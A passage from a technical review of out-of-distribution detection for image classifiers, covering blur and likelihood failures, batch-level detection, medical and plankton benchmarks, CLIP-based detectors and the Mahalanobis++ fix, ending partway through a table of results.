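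Training on augmented images improves detection on the near sets. AugMix raises MSP's near score by 2.4 points and SHE's by 8.5, to 69.66, the best near score in Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum results. It barely changes SHE's far score and lowers GradNorm's from 83.49 to 81.29. Other augmentation methods lower far scores more. PixMix, for example, reduces GradNorm's to 70.00, and Zhang and colleagues leave the reason to future research. Augmentation also doesn't remove the underlying errors, as the best accuracy it achieves on the mixed set of known images is 57.82%.

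More recent work hasn't clearly changed this. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares its method with others that modify a network's activations, in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. A version of the older ASH method performs best, and the new method is only comparable to the rest.

In *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) use an image generator to replace the part of a training picture that identifies its class, while keeping much of the background. They then train the classifier on the altered pictures as outliers, which should make it rely on the object. With ImageNet-200 as the known set, this gives a near-OOD AUROC of 88.5, compared with 84.84 for outlier exposure in OpenOOD v1.5. However, the score measures detection of new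 classes, and a detector that ignores backgrounds may still react to blur.

### Why blur can make a picture look more normal

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and fail to flag a damaged picture. Viviers and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 pictures at five severities. Their detectors, which were meant to flag every corrupted picture, are generative models that learn what the training pictures look like without using class labels. Each cell gives the AUROC at the lowest severity and then at the highest.

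| Corruption | GLOW, likelihood | GLOW, combined score | CovariateFlow, combined score | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.5 / 99.8 | 75.6 / 99.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 44.3 / 5.2 | 48.7 / 82.0 | 50.1 / 89.4 | 48.7 / 95.1 |
| Reduced contrast | 39.2 / 2.2 | 49.6 / 91.0 | 55.3 / 95.9 | 48.2 / 45.0 |
| All 19 kinds | 60.7 / 57.7 | 63.1 / 75.6 | 65.9 / 81.7 | 58.2 / 75.6 |

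GLOW detects noise perfectly, but in 95% of pairs it rates a heavily blurred picture as more normal than a clean one. Defocus, motion and zoom blur give similar results. Glass blur is an exception, with scores between 79 and 88, probably because it also shuffles neighbouring pixels. These extremes don't show in the average over all 19 kinds of corruption, which stays between 57 and 61 at every severity.

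GLOW is a normalizing flow, a network that converts a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ through reversible steps. Training makes $z$ follow a simple bell-shaped distribution $p_Z$, so the model can calculate how probable any picture is:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term corrects for how much the steps stretch or compress the space around the picture. The detector treats a low likelihood $p(x)$ as a sign of novelty.

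Flows mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and learn less about what the picture shows. A simplified example shows how this explains the results. Suppose a flow models the difference $d$ between neighbouring pixels as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each difference then contributes $-d^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, which is −0.5 for a typical clean difference of $\sigma$. Noise that doubles the difference lowers the contribution to −2, while blur that halves it raises the contribution to −0.125. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 3,000 such values, so even slight smoothing raises the likelihood substantially. Lowering the contrast has the same effect because it also shrinks the differences.

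The blurred picture is therefore more probable than a typical real picture. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, even though most sequences contain about 60. A test that flags only improbable sequences would accept 100 heads in a row.

Viviers and colleagues fix this by flagging deviations in both directions. Their combined score measures how far the log-likelihood lies from its average for ordinary pictures, and does the same for its gradient, which describes how sharply the likelihood changes when the pixels change:

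$$S(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x)-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{\lVert\nabla_x \log p(x)\rVert-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two quantities. With this score, GLOW's result for the heaviest blur rises from 5.2 to 82.0. Viviers and colleagues' own model, CovariateFlow, also splits each picture into coarse structure and fine detail, and learns which fine detail normally goes with which structure. The split alone doesn't solve the problem, since CovariateFlow still gets only 4.4 on the heaviest blur when scored by likelihood.

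These are failures of likelihood scores, and they don't carry over directly to detectors such as MSP and energy. When William Yang and colleagues tested networks with random weights, they found almost the reverse pattern.

### How strong is the evidence on slight corruption?

At the lowest severity, all four detectors in the table are close to chance on Gaussian blur, and the best average over all 19 kinds of corruption is 65.9. Viviers and colleagues also tested corrupted ImageNet-200 pictures, and the best average at the lowest severity was 65.6. The blur results are good evidence that generative detectors miss slight blur in a single picture. But three of the four detect even the mildest Gaussian noise almost perfectly, so the finding doesn't apply to every slight corruption.

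Detectors may also miss slight corruption that already makes the classifier less accurate, but the evidence for this stronger claim is thin. The generative detectors work without a classifier, so their results don't show whether the blur they miss would cause errors. OpenOOD v1.5 reports accuracy alongside detection, but for a pool that mixes all severities of corruption with artwork and ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 65 to 68 for three post-hoc scores on ImageNet-C, but each figure covers the whole set. A proper test would report a classifier's accuracy and a detector's alarms side by side for each kind and severity of corruption, and such results are not yet available for the common post-hoc scores.

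A missed shift may also do little harm. If slight blur lowers accuracy from 76% to 73%, most pictures keep the same label, and a failure detector needs to flag only the misclassified ones. It could do that well even if it could barely distinguish slightly blurred pictures from clean ones.

### What a batch can show that one picture can't

A shift too small to see in one picture can be obvious in the average of many. GLOW's AUROC of 44.3 for the mildest Gaussian blur corresponds, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, to a change in the average score of about 0.2 standard deviations. Individual scores vary far more than that. But the average of $n$ independent scores varies less as $n$ grows, by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the probability of telling a shifted batch from a clean one is

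$$\text{AUROC}_n = \Phi\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one picture this is 56%, for 100 pictures 92%, and for 400 pictures 99.8%. (The single-picture figure is 56% and not 44% because the formula counts a change in either direction as suspicious.)

This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it assumes that the pictures are independent. Consecutive frames from a camera are nearly identical, so 400 of them contain much less information than 400 separate photographs. An alarm for the batch doesn't identify which pictures the classifier got wrong. A change of scene, such as driving from a city into a forest, could also shift the average as much as a dirty lens does.

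Batches can also help a detector find new classes while the conditions change. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, study streams in which the same corruption affects known and novel pictures alike, as rain would on a road. (This is Wooseok Lee, not the Lee of the Mahalanobis score.) Their method, DART, leaves the classifier unchanged and works as follows:

1. In the first batch, split the pictures into probably known and probably novel by their MSP scores, and average the features of each group. The two averages serve as reference points.
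2. In each later batch, measure a picture's distance $d_K$ to the known reference point and $d_N$ to the novel one. Its novelty score is $d_K/(d_K+d_N)$, averaged over several layers of the network.
3. Split the batch again by this score, leave out extreme pictures, and move each reference point part of the way towards its group's new average.
4. At regular intervals, compare the reference points with the pictures that MSP considers known, and swap the two points if they seem to have changed places.

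When blur moves the features of known and novel pictures together, the reference points move with them. Lee and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and five datasets of novel pictures, using the convolutional network RegNetY-16GF. Their results for corrupted pictures are averages over 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity.

| Detector | Clean pictures | All pictures corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
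| MSP | 86.94 | 72.81 |
| Energy | 85.52 | 76.15 |
| ODIN | 81.86 | 80.01 |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.87 | 37.77 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.57 | 26.25 |
| DART | 96.13 | 89.05 |

The nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores fall far below chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the clean training pictures no longer work as a reference once corruption has shifted all the test pictures. The size of the drop depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, with an AugMix-trained classifier, the nearest-neighbour score falls only from 81.16 to 65.35.

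DART's scores also vary widely between the novel sets, which its average doesn't show. It scores 99.43 on corrupted textures but 66.63 on corrupted ImageNet-O, whose pictures come from the larger ImageNet collection. The ImageNet-O score is only 4.5 points higher than MSP's. On the corrupted scene photographs in Places, DART scores 92.96, although more than half of the Places pictures that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked contain known objects. DART may therefore be responding to features that the pictures in a collection share, as well as to new classes.

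That would fit how the method works, since it needs the novel pictures in a stream to form a recognisable group. In the main experiments, half of every batch is novel, and each stream draws its novel pictures from a single collection. When Lee and colleagues mixed all five collections, using a ResNet-50, AUROC fell to 68.08. They consider such a mixture unlikely in practice, because medical scans won't suddenly appear in a road camera's footage. They also report that tracking remains reliable when only 1% of the pictures are novel, provided that the reference points have settled early on, but tractors are rarer than that on most roads.

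## Medical and underwater images: unknowns from a working domain

Most of the novel images so far came from general photo collections. Hospital scanners and underwater cameras produce a narrower range of novel images, and researchers in both fields have built tests around them.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, sorted the images that a diagnostic system should reject into three groups:

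- Unrelated images, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model. Their tests also included ordinary photographs and handwritten digits.
- Wrongly acquired images, such as a blurry X-ray, or a side view sent to a model trained on frontal views.
- Correctly taken images of a disease that the training data lacked.

The detectors were tested on frontal and side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and slides of lymph node tissue. The chest X-ray classifiers were trained on 10 of the 14 labelled findings. The other four served as unseen diseases: enlarged heart, nodule, mass, and pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

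Many detectors performed adequately on the first two groups in chest X-rays and retinal photographs. On unseen diseases in chest X-rays, no detector was significantly more accurate than guessing across the repeated trials, even though Cao and colleagues fitted each one using examples of one unseen disease before testing it on the other three.

The detectors are old, and the test covers few diseases. Cao and colleagues held out four findings already labelled in the X-ray collections, rather than recording what arrives at a hospital. They had no suitable data on unseen diseases for the tissue slides. Half of every test set was novel, a far higher share than a clinic would see.

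### What happens to a missed pneumothorax

*CheXseen* (Shi, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) found that chest X-ray models tend to label diseases outside their training set as "no disease". If a model has never been trained on pneumothorax and its detector lets an X-ray showing it through, the model will most likely give it that label.

If a hospital uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, an X-ray of a collapsed lung labelled "no disease" goes to the back of the queue, and the patient may wait for hours. If nobody reads the X-rays with that label, the patient may go home with the collapsed lung. The label removes the reason to look at the X-ray again, whereas a tractor labelled as a truck is still treated as a vehicle.

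The outcome is better if the patient also has a disease the model was trained to detect. Shi and colleagues found that models still detect known diseases when an unseen one is present, so a radiologist would probably look at that X-ray anyway. They also found that the features just before the output help to detect unseen diseases, given a small labelled set of those diseases. These features therefore contain some information about the unseen disease, but using it requires examples of diseases that were supposed to be unknown.

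### OpenMIBOOD: three medical tests

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extends the OpenOOD code to medical images. It uses 14 datasets to build three tests, each named after its known data.

| Test and classifier's task | Shifted known images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIDOG: tell dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue | Other slide scanners | Other cancers, some from dogs, often with another scanner or stain | Cervical and breast cell samples with different stains |
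| PhaKIR: name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Medium or heavy smoke | Other instruments in gallbladder, bowel and pig kidney surgery | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| OASIS-3: tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in brain MRI | Another type of MRI image, another scanner | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans of the same people | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

Gutbrod and colleagues want a detector to flag the shifted images even though their labels are known, whereas a full-spectrum test counts flagging them as an error. They argue that medical training data is often too scarce for a classifier to work reliably on images from a new scanner, so a warning is useful.

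Their near-OOD group is also broader than OpenOOD's because it includes images that differ enough from the training data to make the classifier unreliable, even though their labels still apply. For example, the label "Alzheimer's disease" still applies to a CT scan of someone with the disease, but brain shrinkage is harder to see on it.

They ran 24 post-hoc detectors. Each cell in the table gives AUROC for MIDOG, PhaKIR and OASIS-3, in that order. MDSEns combines Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance over several layers of the network, while MDS uses only the last features.

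| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Shifted known images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDSEns | 91.84 / 97.11 / 99.46 | 100.00 / 98.50 / 100.00 | 99.19 / 65.05 / 100.00 |
| ViM | 62.67 / 81.14 / 98.40 | 84.78 / 55.34 / 100.00 | 59.73 / 72.39 / 98.82 |
| MDS | 63.21 / 76.48 / 96.15 | 90.91 / 51.47 / 100.00 | 58.60 / 56.04 / 96.31 |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.63 / 55.44 / 97.66 | 90.18 / 37.75 / 100.00 | 57.97 / 34.05 / 98.78 |
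| ASH | 56.02 / 40.17 / 76.52 | 82.70 / 65.08 / 91.48 | 53.93 / 45.99 / 70.71 |
| MSP | 55.90 / 50.16 / 53.50 | 80.91 / 32.51 / 78.45 | 53.37 / 32.04 / 36.95 |
| Energy | 56.85 / 40.18 / 49.39 | 84.45 / 34.34 / 69.65 | 54.46 / 31.99 / 33.86 |

The best detectors on ImageNet are not the best here. Averaged over the near-OOD images of the three tests, the top four are MDSEns (96.14), ViM (80.74), Residual (79.82) and MDS (78.61). Residual is the part of ViM that measures how far an image's features deviate in directions where the training images barely vary. On ImageNet's near-OOD images, the same four rank 23rd, 19th, 24th and 22nd out of 24. SCALE, a successor to ASH, ranks first there with 81.36 but scores only 59.67 on the medical images.

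Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may give the known images more compact features. Having few classes probably also hurts the scores that use the classifier's output. With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. This is why MSP and GEN, which differ on ImageNet, get identical AUROCs on every OASIS-3 dataset.

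The medical scores are somewhat optimistic because Gutbrod and colleagues chose each detector's settings using validation images from the same near-OOD collections they later tested on.

### The best detector mostly notices the scanner

MDSEns's score of 91.84 on MIDOG's near-OOD images is an average over seven sets. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, it scores 98.95 or higher on five of them, but 71.50 on domain 5 and 73.78 on domain 7. The slides in these two domains came from the same institute, scanner and staining procedure as the known ones, and only the type of tumour changed.

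Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that MDSEns depends heavily on changes in appearance, which its early layers pick up, and they mark its results as potentially misleading. At a threshold that flags 95% of the domain 5 images, MDSEns also flags 84% of the known images. (The paper describes FPR95 the other way round, but its values are multiples of 1/251, which matches the 251 images in the known test set.) No other detector exceeds 65 on domain 5 or 60 on domain 7.

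Domains 5 and 7 are the closest OpenMIBOOD comes to testing novelty from a single instrument, and the detectors do badly on them. But it isn't clear that the detectors should flag these images, because the classifier may well label a dividing cell correctly even when it comes from another kind of tumour.

*DIsoN* (2025), a later method that compares each test image directly with the training data, made modest progress on MIDOG. A variant of it averages 69.0 on the near-OOD sets, 4.9% better than ViM, the best post-hoc detector in that comparison.

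The scanner problem also casts doubt on the results on brain scans. ViM gets 98.19 on scans with strokes and 97.01 on scans with tumours, but it also gets 97.63 on scans of the known classes from a different scanner. The stroke and tumour scans come from other collections, so ViM could get its high scores without responding to either disease. *CLASP* (2026), which tests detectors based on vision-language models, also pairs healthy brains from OASIS-3 with tumours from another collection, so the same doubt applies to its results.

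MSP scores 63.28 on the stroke scans. The classifier's "cognitively normal" outputs are nearly the same for stroke scans as for known scans, so its confidence gives little reason to check a stroke patient's scan.

### Robotic instruments labelled as graspers

In the surgery test, the classifier is more confident about some new instruments than about known ones. Its average confidence in the label "Grasper" is 79% for images of known instruments and 94% for images of robotic instruments. The robotic instruments' features also cluster near those of the graspers, and Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses the label for instruments that fit no other class.

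MSP gets 34.61 on the robotic instruments and energy gets 14.38, both far below chance. ViM gets 91.73, but it may be responding to the surroundings, because these images also show a different operation, performed on pigs. ViM falls to 68.44 when the instruments are new but the operation is a gallbladder removal, as in the training images. MDSEns still gets 96.65 on those images, though they also come from a different collection than the training images.

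Some of the other below-chance scores may come from how the researchers built the test. MSP rates a clear frame as more unusual than a frame with medium smoke in 76% of pairs. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often away from the instrument, in parts of the frame that the classifier has little need to use. But the clear test frames all come from one operation that supplied no training frames, while the smoky ones come from five operations, four of which did. The smoky frames may therefore score as less unusual because they look more like the training frames.

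Similarly, MSP gets 28.45 on the polyp images because the classifier confidently answers "No-Instrument". That answer is nearly always correct, since only 10 of the 1,000 images in that collection contain an instrument.

OpenMIBOOD is closer to hospital work than ImageNet is, but its unknowns still depend on which datasets were publicly available. A camera set up for gallbladder surgery is unlikely to record a cataract operation or a pig's kidney. Gutbrod and colleagues also left out poor-quality stroke scans and, in some of the surgical datasets, frames with several instruments. They reasonably wanted to control what changed between datasets, but a hospital system would encounter such images. Later papers still use these datasets. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), for example, keeps the official splits and classifiers but retunes the detectors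 for each test, since most were developed on natural images.

### Plankton from a single collection

Differences between scanners and hospitals matter less when a test's known and novel images come from the same place. Han, He and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, using an existing collection of plankton images from Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. Some of the species are of practical concern, such as jellyfish, which can clog a power station's cooling system.

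They divided the collection's 92 categories into three groups and added a fourth from elsewhere:

- The known classes are 54 kinds of plankton that are common at the bay's water intake or important to monitor.
- The near-OOD group has 26 other biological categories, such as larval stages and small crustaceans called ostracods.
- The first far-OOD group has 12 categories of clutter, including bubbles, body fragments and particles.
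- The second far-OOD group consists of seven general image sets, including CIFAR-10, house numbers and textures.

Han and colleagues trained nine networks from scratch, three times each, and tested 22 post-hoc detectors. The table gives AUROC for some of them.

| Detector | Near-OOD plankton | Bubbles and particles | General images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViM | 96.26 | 97.57 | 99.97 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.40 | 96.67 | 99.98 |
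| Nearest neighbour | 94.85 | 95.17 | 98.13 |
| MSP | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 |
| Energy | 94.73 | 87.53 | 94.05 |
| ASH | 91.86 | 91.89 | 74.20 |

ViM has the best score on the first two groups and is almost perfect on the third. MSP reverses the usual order, as it did on CIFAR-100, and has its worst score on general images. Of the 22 detectors, 16 do better on near-OOD plankton than on bubbles and particles.

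The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Han and colleagues chose the best network for each detector separately for the near-OOD test and for the two far-OOD tests together. Energy's near-OOD score comes from a DenseNet and its far-OOD scores from a vision transformer, so the difference between them isn't only due to the images. Choosing networks by their test results also makes all the scores somewhat too high.

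Even so, these near-OOD scores are far above the 76 to 82 typical of ImageNet, and a change of image source can't easily explain them. They are good evidence that detectors can detect new classes from a working instrument's own domain, but weaker evidence that they can detect classes that closely resemble the known ones. Han and colleagues put categories in the near-OOD group because they were related to the known ones in form or ecology but rarer or less important to monitor, so some may look quite unlike any known class.

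The classifiers are also very accurate. The vision transformer labels 90.5% of known images correctly, and the others label between 94.9% and 96.2% correctly. On near-OOD images, 15 of the 22 detectors do best with one of the three DenseNets, which are the three most accurate classifiers. This only weakly supports the link that Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and detection. Most of the other classifiers are nearly as accurate, so the DenseNets' design may matter more than their accuracy.

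### How many accepted images are plankton

The plankton test comes closest to what an instrument records in the field, but the researchers still chose which categories would count as unknown. All 92 categories already had names, so the test can't include an organism that nobody had labelled. It also doesn't measure how often each kind of object passes the camera. *Improving Rare Class Recognition of Marine Plankton With Hard Negative Mining* (Walker, 2021) reports that the classes of interest in ocean imaging are often far outnumbered by everything else.

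Han and colleagues emphasise the version of FPR95 that treats known images as the positives, because a monitoring station must not discard rare target species. When the threshold accepts 95% of known plankton, ViM also accepts 23% of near-OOD plankton and 14% of bubbles and particles. Accepting 99% of known plankton raises these figures to 64% and 46%.

If 100 of every 10,000 objects were known plankton and the rest were bubbles and particles, ViM at the 95% threshold would accept 95 of the plankton and about 1,370 of the other objects. Only about 6 in 100 accepted images would show known plankton, even though the AUROC for this task is 97.57.

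## Large pretrained models: how far scale closes the gap

Many of the detectors discussed so far ran on networks trained only on the classes they were meant to know. If those classes include trucks but not tractors, training does little to teach the network what separates the two. A network pretrained on a much larger and more varied dataset may already have learned the difference, so near-OOD detection could improve without a better detector.

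In 2021, Stanislav Fort and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the novel data. AUROC rose to more than 96%, from about 85% for the best earlier method. The results in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) show a similar jump. Müller and Hein ran one detector on several CIFAR-100 classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known pictures. Averaged over six novel sets, the detector accepted 73% of novel pictures with a ResNet-18 and 19% with a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

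ImageNet-21K contains airplanes, cats and trucks, however, so these transformers had already seen most of CIFAR-10's "novel" classes.

On ImageNet, early results were more mixed. Zhang and colleagues tried two large pretrained models in OpenOOD v1.5. CLIP, which is trained on images and their captions, helped detect far-OOD images but did not clearly help with near-OOD ones. A simple classifier trained on the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, helped with both.

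### Detecting novelty by name

CLIP turns a picture into a vector $h$ and a phrase such as "a photo of a truck" into a vector $t$, and its training pushes matching pairs together. It can therefore classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the known classes. In 2022, Yifei Ming and colleagues turned this into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM):

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{h \cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h \cdot t_j/\tau}}$$

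Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes small differences in similarity count more. MCM is MSP with class names in place of trained classes, and it has the same weakness. Suppose an image of a tractor, which is not one of the classes, has a similarity of 0.28 to "truck", 0.23 to "bus", 0.22 to "car" and 0.15 to "cyclist". With $\tau = 0.01$, "truck" gets a probability of 99%.

NegLabel, which Xue Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, adds the names of other things. With $P$ for the known names and $N$ for the added ones, the novelty score is the share of the total that goes to the added names:

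$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} e^{h \cdot t_n/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in P} e^{h \cdot t_k/\tau} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{h \cdot t_n/\tau}}$$

If $N$ includes "tractor", with a similarity of 0.31, the score is 95%. If the best match in $N$ is "plough", at 0.24, the score is only 2%, and the detector misses the tractor.

NegLabel is likely to leave out "tractor" because it picks the names least similar to the known ones. That should hurt detection most on near-OOD pictures, and results from Adaloglou and colleagues fit this. When they raised the number of added names from 10,000 to 40,000, which includes names closer to the known classes, AUROC rose from 82.7 to 88.4 on ImageNet-OOD and from 82.8 to 85.1 on the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). On iNaturalist's plants, a far-OOD set, it fell from 99.4 to 98.6.

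### ClusterMine: a dictionary instead of class names

Adaloglou and colleagues' own method, ClusterMine, doesn't prune the added names at all. It doesn't need the names of the known classes either, because it finds suitable ones itself:

1. Sort the training pictures into 4,000 clusters by their CLIP image features.
2. Match every picture to the closest of about 79,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database.
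3. Give each cluster the word that most of its pictures matched. Several clusters may get the same word.
4. Treat these words as the known names and all the others as added names, and apply the same formula as NegLabel.

The table gives AUROC with ViT-H, a large version of CLIP, and ImageNet-1K as the known set. NegLabel uses 40,000 added names.

| Novel set | MCM | NegLabel | ClusterMine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
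| SSB | 79.69 | 85.13 | 86.04 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 89.65 | 88.40 | 91.53 |
| NINCO | 88.78 | 90.26 | 92.87 |
| Textures, cleaned subset | 91.75 | 90.44 | 93.45 |
| ImageNet-O | 91.30 | 90.10 | 93.57 |
| NINCOv2 | 92.50 | 94.53 | 95.86 |
| OpenImage-O | 96.64 | 95.79 | 96.93 |
| iNaturalist plants | 96.62 | 98.64 | 99.00 |

NINCOv2 is a hand-picked collection from older test sets, and all three methods score higher on it than on NINCO, so the 95.86 is weak evidence of how well a detector catches novelty that closely resembles its training data. ClusterMine averages 89.5 on SSB and NINCO, OpenOOD's two near sets (assuming that "SSB" here means the hard ImageNet classes). That is clearly better than the highest near-OOD score in Shin and Kim's tests, about 85.

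Most of that advantage comes from the size of the model. With the much smaller ViT-B version of CLIP, ClusterMine gets 84.16 on NINCO and 76.33 on SSB-hard. Its near-OOD average of 80.3 is no better than the best near-OOD scores on an ordinary ResNet-50, and its far-OOD average of 89.6 is worse than the 95.7 that ASH gets on that network.

The dictionary also makes some of these tests easier. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the added names include nearly all the new classes in SSB and ImageNet-OOD. Fort and colleagues had earlier given CLIP the names of the novel classes directly, and Adaloglou and colleagues object that this makes the task much simpler. Their own method gets most of the same names, among tens of thousands of others. This is a reasonable way to build a detector, since an engineer could also load a dictionary. But the results apply to novelty whose name is in the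 dictionary and which CLIP has learned to match with that name.

ClusterMine's performance depends somewhat on its word list. Its average over six novel sets falls from 94.6 to 92.9 with a different list of 270,000 words, which lacks many of ImageNet's class names. Adding the missing names raises it to 94.1. Adaloglou and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable list may be harder to find in specialised fields.

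The clearest gain is on known classes whose appearance has changed. When all the known pictures are blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones from ImageNet-C, MCM's average falls from 92.5 to 76.2, but ClusterMine's falls only from 94.6 to 88.9. When the known pictures are the artistic ones from ImageNet-R, ClusterMine still scores 88.3 on NINCO. MSP on a ResNet-50 was below chance at separating shifted known pictures from OpenOOD's near sets, so the improvement is large, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

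### Why vector length misled the Mahalanobis distance

The lowest near-OOD error rates come from classifiers fine-tuned on the known classes after large-scale pretraining. Here too the detector can waste what the network has learned. SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, labels 87.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but with the Mahalanobis score it accepts 58% of NINCO's pictures as known. An older vision transformer with an accuracy of 84.5% accepts only 31%. (These and all later error rates for ImageNet networks are FPR95, novel pictures accepted.)

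Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If each class formed the Gaussian cloud that the Mahalanobis score assumes, its vectors would all have nearly the same length, because the space has so many dimensions. SwinV2-B's vectors vary in length far more than that, both within and between classes, while the older transformer's vary about as much as the assumption allows.

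The detector flagged every NINCO vector from SwinV2-B when Müller and Hein doubled the vectors' length, but accepted all of them when they halved the length or even shrank it to zero.

The reason is similar to the one that made a generative model score blurred pictures as normal. SwinV2-B's features have 1,024 dimensions. A typical known picture deviates from its class average by about one standard deviation in each, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is around 1,024. A vector of zeros has none of this variation. Its squared distance depends only on how far the nearest class average is from zero, and can easily be below 1,024.

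Their fix, Mahalanobis++, which Shin and Kim tested as MDS++, scales every vector to length one before estimating the class averages and covariance and before scoring a test picture. The formula stays the same. With this change, SwinV2-B accepts 31% of NINCO instead of 58%. The change also fixes the failures on black frames and other simple synthetic pictures, which tend to produce short vectors. On three networks, the plain score failed 5, 10 and 14 of Bitterwolf and colleagues' 17 tests, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

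Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks. Scaling the vectors lowered the average error over OpenOOD's five novel sets for 41 of them, and two of the three exceptions were relatives of the older transformer, whose vectors were already well behaved. On the near sets, scaling lowered the error averaged over all networks from 62.5% to 52.9%, compared with 65.6% for MSP.

They also found that photographs of new classes often have longer feature vectors than photographs of known classes. Vaze and colleagues reported the opposite for their networks, so vector length alone isn't a reliable sign of novelty in large pretrained models.

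### How much comes from having seen the classes

Müller and Hein's list includes ten pairs of networks. Both networks in a pair have the same architecture, but one was trained on ImageNet-1K alone and the other was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table shows the near-OOD error of Mahalanobis++ for six of the pairs.

| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet-1K only | Near-OOD error | Accuracy, pretrained on 21K | Near-OOD error |
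| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 86.1% | 53.6% | 88.2% | 31.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 83.5% | 60.5% | 85.1% | 44.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6% | 59.6% | 87.1% | 46.7% |
| DeiT3-L | 85.8% | 60.7% | 87.7% | 47.3% |
| DeiT3-S | 83.4% | 62.4% | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 68.3% | 84.5% | 49.0% |

Pretraining lowers the error in all ten pairs, by 2 to 22 points. Size and accuracy matter less. The small ConvNeXtV2-T with pretraining is less accurate than the large ConvNeXtV2-L without it, but its rate of accepting near-OOD pictures is 9 points lower.

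This could mean that varied training produces better features in general, or that the networks recognise the test classes, as with Galil and colleagues' pretrained networks. All of SSB-hard's new classes and some of NINCO's are in ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that dataset may only have to distinguish classes it has already been trained on from the smaller set treated as in-distribution.

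Pretraining helps more on NINCO than on SSB-hard, whereas it should help most on SSB-hard if overlap were the whole explanation. For SwinV2-B, the error on NINCO falls from 52% to 31%, while the near-OOD averages imply a fall on SSB-hard from about 67% to 62%. But SSB-hard's many label errors make any improvement there look smaller than it is. Separating the two explanations would require a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K without the test classes, which Müller and Hein did not have.

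If a road classifier learned what tractors are in pretraining and its detector flags them, the system works, and an engineer may not care at first that the network had seen tractors before. But this result can't be used to predict how the detector will handle objects that were also absent from pretraining. Seeing a class in pretraining doesn't guarantee detection either, since networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K still mistook viceroys for monarchs.

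Nobody can reliably list the classes that a web-trained model hasn't seen. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that the training data for most such models isn't public, and that collecting very rare objects doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen them.

### What large models still fail to recognise

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, start from the model instead of a class list. They call a concept out-of-distribution for a model if the model fails to match a picture of it with its name. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, came out in October 2026 and contains 560 phrases in seven categories. They built it in four steps:

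1. Collect about 47,000 usable pictures of these concepts from web searches and image generators.
2. Remove pictures that look too much like one of ImageNet-1K's classes.
3. Remove pictures that look too much like a set of rarer concepts from ImageNet-21K. This leaves the full set of 30,752.
4. Select the pictures that match their own phrase poorly. These 14,285 form the hard subset.

All the filtering used one model, the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP that OpenAI released in 2021.

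They then tested 37 CLIP-type models, the newest from 2025. For each model, they measured the highest similarity between each of 2,000 ordinary pictures of digits, pets and common objects and any phrase in the benchmark, then set a threshold that about 5% of the pictures exceeded. A benchmark picture counts as recognised if its similarity to its own phrase is above that threshold. This is a strict test, since a model might rank the right phrase first and still score below the threshold.

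| Category | Full set, all models | Hard subset, all models | Hard subset, 2025 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-grained classes and textures | 57.4% | 24.6% | 28.2% |
| Concepts affected by change over time | 42.9% | 30.9% | 43.8% |
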